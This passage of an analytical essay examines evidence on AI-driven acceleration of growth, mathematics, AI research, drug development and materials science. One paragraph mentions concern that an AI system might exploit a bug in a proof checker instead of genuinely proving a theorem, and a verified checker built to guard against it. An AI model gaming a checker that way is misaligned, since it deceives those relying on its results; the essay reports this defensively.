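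McCluskey thinks his assumptions would produce his forecast in Jones and Tonetti's model, but he doesn't run it. As a rough check, automation's contribution to growth is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, divided by (1 − sigma). With sigma at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 percent a year, growth of 30 percent requires that share to be about 21 percent. That is five times the rate in computer manufacturing and twelve times the rate in private business. It might be possible if one kind of robot can learn most physical jobs. But METR's tasks are done on computers, and McCluskey mostly asserts that the same trend will hold for physical work.

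Charles Jones's case for slower change comes mostly from history. Earlier waves of automation left growth near 2 percent, and electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005, which suggests the last part of a task can take far longer to automate than the first. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

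These technologies were all narrower than the AI McCluskey has in mind, so they can't rule out a break with the past, and Jones doesn't claim they do. He and Tonetti describe their two versions as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. He believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article, he writes that growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to a note in the translation, he finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026.

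### Signs that would separate the two paths

Economic growth is the most obvious sign of which path the economy is on, because the two paths differ from the beginning. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent and implies more than 5 percent by 2026. The United States has grown much more slowly, so the simulation's dates make sense only as a count of years since the whole economy began to behave like computing. If that began in 2027, the explosion would come in the 2060s.

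In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on American productivity growth still appears small, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis by June 2026, when most companies used AI lightly or not at all, so the finding is better evidence of AI's early effect than of its effect over the next few years.

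A few years of growth above 4 percent would be strong evidence against the slow path, in which growth stays below 2.5 percent for decades. Even some sceptics expect growth to rise to about that level. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, but they consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, which is about where the fast path starts.

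Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. If they win, that would be evidence against the forecast that the economy will double every year in the 2030s. It would do little to test Jones and Tonetti's two paths, because even the fast one has growth of only 7 to 9 percent in 2033, depending on the version.

Measuring the automation share again may not help much, because estimates from a language model are probably too rough to distinguish the slow path from a faster one. If people now do 18 percent of tasks, then after five years they would do about 16.5 percent on the slow path and 14.7 percent if machines took over 4 percent of the remainder each year.

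Economists could learn more by tracking the cost of using a robot and the cost of using a person for the same physical job, such as picking fruit, wiring a house or preparing laboratory samples. If machines in general improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, their advantage doubles in about 19 years, and the robot's relative cost would fall by about 16 percent over five years. At 9.5 points, the advantage doubles in about seven years, and the relative cost would fall by about 38 percent over five years.

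Another sign to watch is the share of income that goes to computers, which should rise if AI takes over new tasks faster than computing gets cheaper. To count as evidence of this, the rise would have to last longer than the one in the late 1990s, which ended after a few years.

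## What happens where research is done on a computer

Much of the work that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades is physical. Mathematics and theoretical computer science involve almost no physical work, so if physical work holds research back, these fields should speed up first. AI research is a less pure test because it requires experiments, though researchers run them on computers. In 2026, AI solved famous problems in mathematics and computer science much sooner than forecasters had expected. There is far less evidence that AI research has become faster.

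### From Erdős to Riemann in six months

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) begins with OpenAI's announcement in May 2026 that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids and carries a million-dollar prize. Its agents took 88 hours, though they built on earlier research by people, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). In October, OpenAI released several hundred results at once.

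On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a particular function equals zero. Mathematicians use those zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

Three months earlier, Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude did raise the proven minimum fraction of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. A Scientific American article, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasts on the website Metaculus pointed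 to the 2040s as recently as July and were still far from 2026 just before the announcement.

The timeline in Alpöge's letter covers less than six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that he built on, to 16 November. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Quanta Magazine described months of repeated, expert-guided work. Both could be right if the months include work that came before the decisive idea. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two techniques from a much simpler problem and steered Claude to a setting where they might work again. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

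So a person probably still did an essential task, but Clancy's argument holds only if the human tasks are slow as well as essential. An essential task delays a project only by the time it takes, and this one seems to have taken weeks or months.

A list of solved problems doesn't show how fast mathematics as a whole is moving, because it leaves out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. The companies also duplicate each other's work. Alpöge and a colleague were working on a rival solution when OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same 1979 conjecture within hours of each other, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The conjecture, known as "VP versus VNP", is about which calculations have no fast method. Growth economists allow for such duplication when they assume that doubling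 the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas. Two companies with similar models and an interest in the same famous problems may duplicate more work than human researchers do.

### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A person or AI system writing a Lean proof has to break the argument down until every step applies a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. Checking the steps takes no insight, so the kernel works just as well on an argument that nobody understands.

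Before computers checked proofs, other mathematicians had to read them, which could take years. Sutherland ran all 175,187 files of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis through Lean's kernel on the day of release (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A second checker, which other programmers had written independently, needed 28 minutes for the full proof. The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

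They had to establish four things: that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this statement and no other, and that every step is valid. Computers can check the last three. The first needs people who know both Lean and number theory, but they only have to read the statement, not the 17 million lines that follow. Experts had already vetted this statement because it was part of Mathlib. If a theorem uses new definitions, experts have to vet those too, and if they missed a mistake, the proof would be valid but would prove the wrong statement.

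The checkers can have faults too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that programmers found a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, because AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has seen no system try this unless someone asked it to, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. This is a small example of Hall's point that new tools create new tasks for people, although here better software can do most of the new work.

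Fast proof checking helps more when finding proofs is also fast, because otherwise finding them becomes the bottleneck. Both became much faster in 2026, which may be why mathematics changed so abruptly.

### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

Computers can also check old proofs. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians spent decades proving that their list of these groups was complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the whole proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

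Hardly anyone expected this so soon. *AI写下近百万行代码* (Han, 2026), an article from early September, describes an AI system at Tsinghua University that took about seven months to formalise four of the classification's important theorems. That was already fast, since 15 people had once spent six years on just one of them. A member of the Tsinghua team said the full classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later.

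The Tsinghua project also shows that even research without a laboratory has steps that must wait for earlier ones, so its speed does not rise in proportion to the number of AI agents. The argument for the project's last theorem contained 30,298 statements, and the longest sequence in which each statement depended on the one before had 458 levels. If every statement took the same time, even an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times as fast as one. In practice, running tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast.

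Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair, besides many misprints and other small slips. The most serious problem was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's agents proved it another way. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades, so this work improves the quality of existing knowledge. In formal mathematics, AI seems to be doing the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, which is filling science with errors faster than anyone can find them.

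### Understanding the proofs

People have so far made much less progress understanding the Riemann proof than checking it. *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Alpöge has admitted his code is full of rubbish. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, that passed the same kinds of checks.

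A short proof in code still doesn't explain the ideas behind it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with the help of several AI models. According to his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the draft had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still rested on thirteen assumptions that it didn't prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

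Whether this delay matters depends on what the proof is for. A mathematician who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true can use the result immediately, and hundreds of papers already work out what follows if it is. But mathematicians mainly hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere. By the Fields medallists' standard of understanding, the need for people to learn what the machines have found is now a bottleneck in mathematics. Rubinstein's quick first draft suggests that AI can help with this too, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

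### From 2 to 1.9992

Results in theoretical computer science show a different gap, between discovery and technology. Theorists describe an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. One standard problem, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as many steps. Another is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps.

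For decades, theorists assumed that nobody could lower these exponents at all. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers them from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

The theoretical effect is large. Researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no substantially faster solution either, and those arguments no longer work. Faster algorithms also follow automatically for some problems that theorists had shown to be equivalent to finding shortest routes.

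The practical effect is close to nothing. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6 percent smaller than n². The work would be halved only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, while the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Even 1.6 percent overstates the saving, because the exponent doesn't include fixed overheads, which tend to be large in algorithms like this.

Small changes in an exponent sometimes lead to larger ones. In 1969, Volker Strassen lowered the exponent for multiplying matrices from 3 to 2.81, and programmers use his method for large matrices. Later theorists reached about 2.37, but their methods have so much overhead that nobody uses them. Quanta Magazine describes an even less practical algorithm, from Anthropic, for breaking one kind of encryption. It would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

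A tenfold rise in theorems might add very little to TFP for many years, however impressive the discoveries are. Economists who look only at productivity figures could therefore miss major advances in mathematics.

### The race for elliptic curves

AI has also made quick progress on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists study their solutions in fractions, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful those solutions are. In *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, Bischoff reported in September 2026 that Claude had beaten the record for highest rank in days, after people had searched for years for curves of higher rank. By mid-October the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians.

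Quanta Magazine reported in a November article, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, but with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. The main theoretical question, whether ranks can grow without limit, is still open. Finding more curves can't settle it, because a new record shows only that any limit must be at least that high.

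The article appeared the day before the Riemann proof, which does contain new ideas by Alpöge's account. If so, AI can do more than speed up searches that people have already designed. The elliptic curves show only that a much faster search finds more of what it was built to find. Someone still needs a different idea to advance that particular theory.

### Google DeepMind's missing speed-up

Many forecasts of explosive growth start with AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind looked for this effect in its own work and reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but an internal index of its models' abilities kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment. About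 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The 88 percent is a share of changes, not hours, so it doesn't mean that people do 88 percent of the work. A person who spends five minutes steering a change that once took a day has saved nearly all the work. But writing code is only one part of AI research. If it accounts for a fifth of the cost, Benjamin Jones's formula implies that making code free would speed up research by at most 56 percent when sigma is ½ and 25 percent when sigma is near zero. People could easily miss a gain of that size if it were spread over two or three years.

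A steady index is also consistent with AI having contributed. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would have slowed without extra help, some of which may have come from AI. Clancy's model predicts this pattern, in which machines do more and more of the work while growth stays the same.

That might also explain a different statement from the same laboratory. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). AI could be a major factor even if the gains are no faster than before, or the laboratory may have begun to speed up after the period the October report covers. For that period, a measured trend is better evidence than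 an executive's general remark about his own products.

Trials of programmers were once the main evidence on this question. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR also thought its method had begun to understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. Models have improved so much since that these trials are now mostly of historical interest.

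### Choosing better experiments

Running experiments, rather than writing code, may be what limits AI research. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, which takes expensive computing power, usually called compute. AI could speed up research by choosing more informative experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. They also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

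The comparison is demanding because it uses the best human attempt rather than the average one. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held throughout, the leading model at the end of 2025 had about a quarter of the best experts' efficiency. Much of Google DeepMind's steady trend probably comes from before AI was good at choosing experiments, so the two findings don't conflict.

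TasteVal also measures how much AI can raise the productivity of the remaining tasks, a benefit that Benjamin Jones's ceilings leave out. If a laboratory is limited only by compute for experiments, and AI lets it gain the same knowledge with 1/2.3 of the compute, its research becomes 2.3 times as fast without any new chips.

Eight tasks are too few to support that figure for AI research as a whole, and experiments at the scale of the largest models may require different skills. Another year of doubling every three months would make AI about 37 times as efficient as the best experts, but the trend can't continue indefinitely because at some point a laboratory has to run the experiment that answers its question.

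### Can researchers replace compute?

Whether adding many AI researchers would speed up AI research without more chips depends on sigma between researchers and compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much the companies changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative price of the two changed.

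In their first version, sigma is about 2.6, so researchers can easily replace compute. Sigma is close to zero in their second version, which accounts for the growth of the largest models. Experiments at that scale need more compute every year, and a company with ten times as much compute can't run more of them if each one also needs ten times as much.

The table shows what the two estimates imply if compute stays fixed and both inputs matter equally at the start. The middle column adds Jones's usual value for comparison.

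| Increase in research labour | Sigma near 0 | Sigma = ½ | Sigma = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | no speed-up | 1.8 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 times | no speed-up | 2 times | about 36 times |
| unlimited | no speed-up | 2 times | no ceiling |

Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The first is closer if ideas that work in a small model usually work in a large one, because clever researchers can then learn a lot from small tests, and the second is closer if some ideas show their value only at full scale. Practice in AI laboratories is probably somewhere in between, but the data don't show where.

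The estimates also come from only four companies over about ten years, which is very little evidence. All four were adding compute quickly in those years, so none was in the situation the estimates are applied to, where a hundred times as many researchers suddenly share the same computers.

This uncertainty matters for the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which full automation of software research leads to a singularity within six years. If sigma is close to zero, automated researchers would soon run short of computers, and progress would depend on how fast companies could build chips and power stations. If sigma is 2.6, software could improve very quickly before any new factory opened.

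### Why laboratory science may be different

So far, AI has visibly sped up mathematics, which needs no experiments, but its effect is still hard to see in the field that needs experiments on computers. This is what we would expect if experiments are the bottleneck. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because it sets individual successes in mathematics against a single company's overall trend, and nobody has a comparable index for mathematics.

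AI research is still a better guide than mathematics to biology or materials science. A mathematician who wants ten times as many attempts at a proof can run ten times as many copies of an AI model. An AI researcher who wants more experiments also needs more compute to run them, just as a biologist needs more cells, equipment and technicians. Choosing experiments better would help all of the experimental sciences, but a biologist who needs half as many experiments would still wait just as long for each one.

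Mathematics also has an unusually good test of success. A Lean kernel can check definitively whether a proof is correct in minutes or hours, at little cost, so an AI system can try a step, fail and try again thousands of times. Developers can also use the results to train the next model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks such methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he takes to include AI research. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend very far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

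Both could be partly right, since fields differ in how quickly and clearly they can test an idea. A chemist can find out within days whether a reaction worked, but a doctor may need years to learn whether a drug prolongs life. By then, the AI system that suggested the drug will be long out of date.

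## Whether AI can get round slow experiments and scarce data

Medicine, unlike mathematics, depends on slow experiments. We have good records of how long each stage of drug development takes and how often candidates fail at that stage, so we can calculate where AI would help most.

### From target to approval

Hill and Stein describe how this worked for the HIV drug saquinavir. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers showed that the virus can't make infectious copies of itself without an enzyme called HIV-1 protease, which made the enzyme a promising target for a drug. Structural biologists published its shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit into the enzyme and block it. After toxicity tests and trials in people, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved saquinavir in 1995.

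Trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in a few hundred, and phase 3 tests its effectiveness more rigorously in a larger group. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate how long each stage took, what it cost and how many candidates passed. The last two columns of the table follow from its figures.

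| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per candidate | Candidates that pass | Candidates needed per approved drug | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | $12m | 68% | 11.8 | $139m |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7m | 60% | 8.0 | $57m |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21m | 36% | 4.8 | $101m |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89m | 66% | 1.7 | $154m |
| FDA review | 16 | $3m | 88% | 1.1 | $3m |
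| Total | 117 | $132m | 8.5% | | $454m |

A successful drug takes nearly ten years to develop, and about 70 percent of the money is spent on candidates that fail. Sertkaya and colleagues' own total is higher, at $879 million, mostly because they add the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

The table has no separate stage for finding a target and the first molecules that act on it. Hill and Stein put the usual total at 10 to 15 years, so this search may add several years. Trials also seem to take longer now than the 7.2 years in the table. The median for clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies.

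### Saving time or avoiding failures

The next table compares two cases. In the first, AI makes all laboratory and animal tests instant. This is optimistic, because researchers would still have to wait to see whether the animals fall ill. In the second, AI picks better candidates but the timetable stays the same.

| What AI changes | Years to approval | Approved drugs per 100 that enter trials | Cost per approved drug |
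|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | 12.5 | $454m |
| Laboratory stage becomes instant | 7.2 | 12.5 | $454m |
| Laboratory stage becomes instant and free | 7.2 | 12.5 | $315m |
| Phase 2 success rate doubles | 9.8 | 25 | $306m |
| Failure rate halves in all three phases | 9.8 | 40 | $229m |

Making the laboratory stage instant would bring each drug to patients 2.6 years sooner. That is only a fifth of the total time if trials take ten years, as IQVIA's figure suggests. If the whole process takes 15 years and AI makes everything before the first trial instant, the saving is just over half of the total.

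But the number of new drugs per year stays the same, apart from a temporary bump when the faster ones arrive. If companies put 80 candidates a year into trials, they still get ten approved drugs a year. Doubling the phase 2 success rate gives them 20, though they need to run twice as many phase 3 trials.

Making the laboratory stage both instant and free would cut costs about as much as making better choices would. So the case for better choices over speed is stronger for people who care about how many diseases become treatable than for a company that cares mainly about cost. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* also finds that phase 2 and phase 3 success rates affect efficiency most. It estimates that moving from a median phase 2 success rate to one in the top quarter saves $383 million per approval.

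Benjamin Jones's ceilings leave out gains of this kind.

### AlphaFold in the laboratory

AlphaFold is the clearest case of AI doing a research task that used to need an experiment. Measuring one protein's structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later.

Hill and Stein found that structural biologists went on depositing new structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release, and that leading journals went on publishing them. Biologists should have started doing fewer experiments if predictions could fully replace measurements, but predictions aren't perfect substitutes. One comparison cited by Hill and Stein found that about 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends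 to predict a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may need its shape with a particular molecule attached. Hill and Stein add that scientists may simply prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do.

Researchers did change how they do the experiments. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is much easier if they can start from a similar structure. For proteins with no measured relative, just under half of projects used this shortcut before AlphaFold, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points.

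*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), which Google DeepMind supported, found a larger effect. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures. That is hard to reconcile with a flat total unless other researchers submitted fewer or the adopters' output was already rising. The study matched adopters with similar researchers to make the second explanation less likely, but matching can't rule it out. The flat total is better evidence of whether the whole field sped up.

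AlphaFold 2's effects get weaker further from the laboratory. Papers linked to it were twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers who used it saw no such increase across their work. Links to patents rose about as much as they did for other recent advances in the field. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*, which comes from the group behind the study, calls the impact on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

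Hill and Stein find that early drug research hasn't moved to the newly mapped proteins, though there is no lack of targets. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of those. But a company needs to know what a protein does in a disease before it looks for a drug, and the protein's structure isn't enough to establish that. Basic research on the newly mapped proteins has grown, so drug research may follow. Hill and Stein's drug data are also noisy and cover only about three years after the release.

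### Drugs designed with AI

Trials of AI-designed drugs now give a first idea of whether AI picks better candidates. The drugs pass phase 1 nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026). In phase 2 they pass about 40 percent of the time, no more often than other drugs.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports the same pattern in a newer sample from small companies. AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1 trials 75 percent of the time, much more often than comparable programmes, but the two groups did about equally well in phase 2. The sample is small and has too few phase 3 results to analyse.

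Success in phase 1 depends mostly on whether people tolerate the molecule, while success in phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps patients. So AI may have improved the chemistry without improving the choice of target. Part of the phase 1 advantage may not come from AI, because most of these programmes work on well-understood biology, where unexpected safety problems are rarer.

Even so, the gain is worthwhile. If the phase 1 pass rate rose from 60 to 75 percent and nothing else changed, 100 candidates entering trials would produce 15.6 approvals instead of 12.5, and each approved drug would cost about $39 million less.

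The most advanced example is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. World Pharma Today's *AI crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients* reports that the pill, developed using AI, left more than half of patients with clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks in two phase 3 trials. Taylor's *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* (2026) reports that it then beat Sotyktu, an existing pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

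However, Pharmaceutical Technology's *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill* notes that zasocitinib has the same target as Sotyktu, which won approval in 2022. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but no evidence that AI can find new targets.

Rentosertib will be a better test of that, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that stiffens the lungs. According to PharmaVoice, it improved lung function in a small phase 2 trial and is entering a phase 3 trial in China. The phase 3 trial will run for 52 weeks, which more computing can't shorten.

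There have been failures too. The software company Schrödinger halted its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI discovered drugs clinical trials 2026*. The FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). But development usually takes ten years or more, so a drug whose design began in 2020 would rarely have been approved by then anyway.

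### Robots and new materials

Materials science has no equivalent of clinical trials, so AI might speed up discovery more easily there. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had proposed 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. At the same time, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described an automated laboratory called A-Lab. Its robots mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product, and its software interprets the result and plans the next attempt. The team reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

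Chemists soon disputed both results. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. In the predicted versions, each kind of atom had its own fixed place, but in the known ones different atoms share the same places at random, a difference the automated analysis had missed.

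Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's proposals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many of the proposed compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

These disputes concern AI from 2023, and better software may already interpret X-ray patterns more reliably. Finding out whether a material is useful is harder to automate, because someone has to measure how it conducts and ages, and work out whether a factory can make it cheaply. A robot built to heat powders can't do most of that. A-Lab made the middle of the process faster, but experts had to check its claims, and that checking became the bottleneck.

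### AI advice for beginners

Until robots can do more, AI has to rely on people to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice helps people with almost no laboratory experience. They were mainly worried about misuse, so they chose tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 of the 153 participants access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to work out and carry out the procedures, and received training only in safety and in using language models.

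Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though even this difference could be due to chance. At 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures, more people with AI than without it got that far. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

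With only nine successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit. Its main result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes about sequences. But the use of video to learn how to handle cells suggests a different problem, which is that some laboratory skill is hard to put into words. Experienced scientists already have that skill, so we would learn more about the speed of research from a similar trial with them.

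### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, economists thought they had much better evidence than this. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists, some earlier than others, in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more new product prototypes.

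The Atlantic, the Wall Street Journal and Nature's news section covered the paper, according to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* reports that the student also submitted it to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, one of the field's top journals.

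In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. In the same statement, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had thanked, asked people to stop relying on its findings because they worried that the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science. The site that hosted the paper has since removed it, according to an editor's note on *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an episode of the podcast Good on Paper about the study.

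Piper (2026), in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, calls the paper a "notorious fraud" and a bad start to the debate about whether language models speed up science. The paper had seemed to answer the question that studies of AlphaFold leave open. It reported that the company chose at random who got the tool first, so ambition or talent couldn't explain the results. It also reported results for the same scientists from discovery to patents to products, and the shrinking gains along the way looked like a direct measurement of bottlenecks. Nobody has since published a comparable experiment in an industrial laboratory.

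Without the study, how much AI helps materials scientists is unknown. Losing it isn't evidence that AI doesn't help them, but anyone who raised their estimate in 2024 because of the paper should have lowered it again.

### Running experiments in parallel

Besiroglu suggested to Clancy that one way round slow experiments is to run many at once. Drug companies already depend on this. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, a company that tested one candidate at a time would need about 58 years, on average, to get a drug approved. If it started 12 candidates together, it would have a two-in-three chance of at least one approval within about ten years, for roughly the same money.

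Companies also overlap the stages for a single drug. Phase 1 studies last 28 months on average, but phase 2 starts after 17. If companies ran the stages one after another, they would take 147 months instead of 117. But with overlapping stages, a company sometimes pays for a phase 2 trial of a drug that phase 1 would have ruled out.

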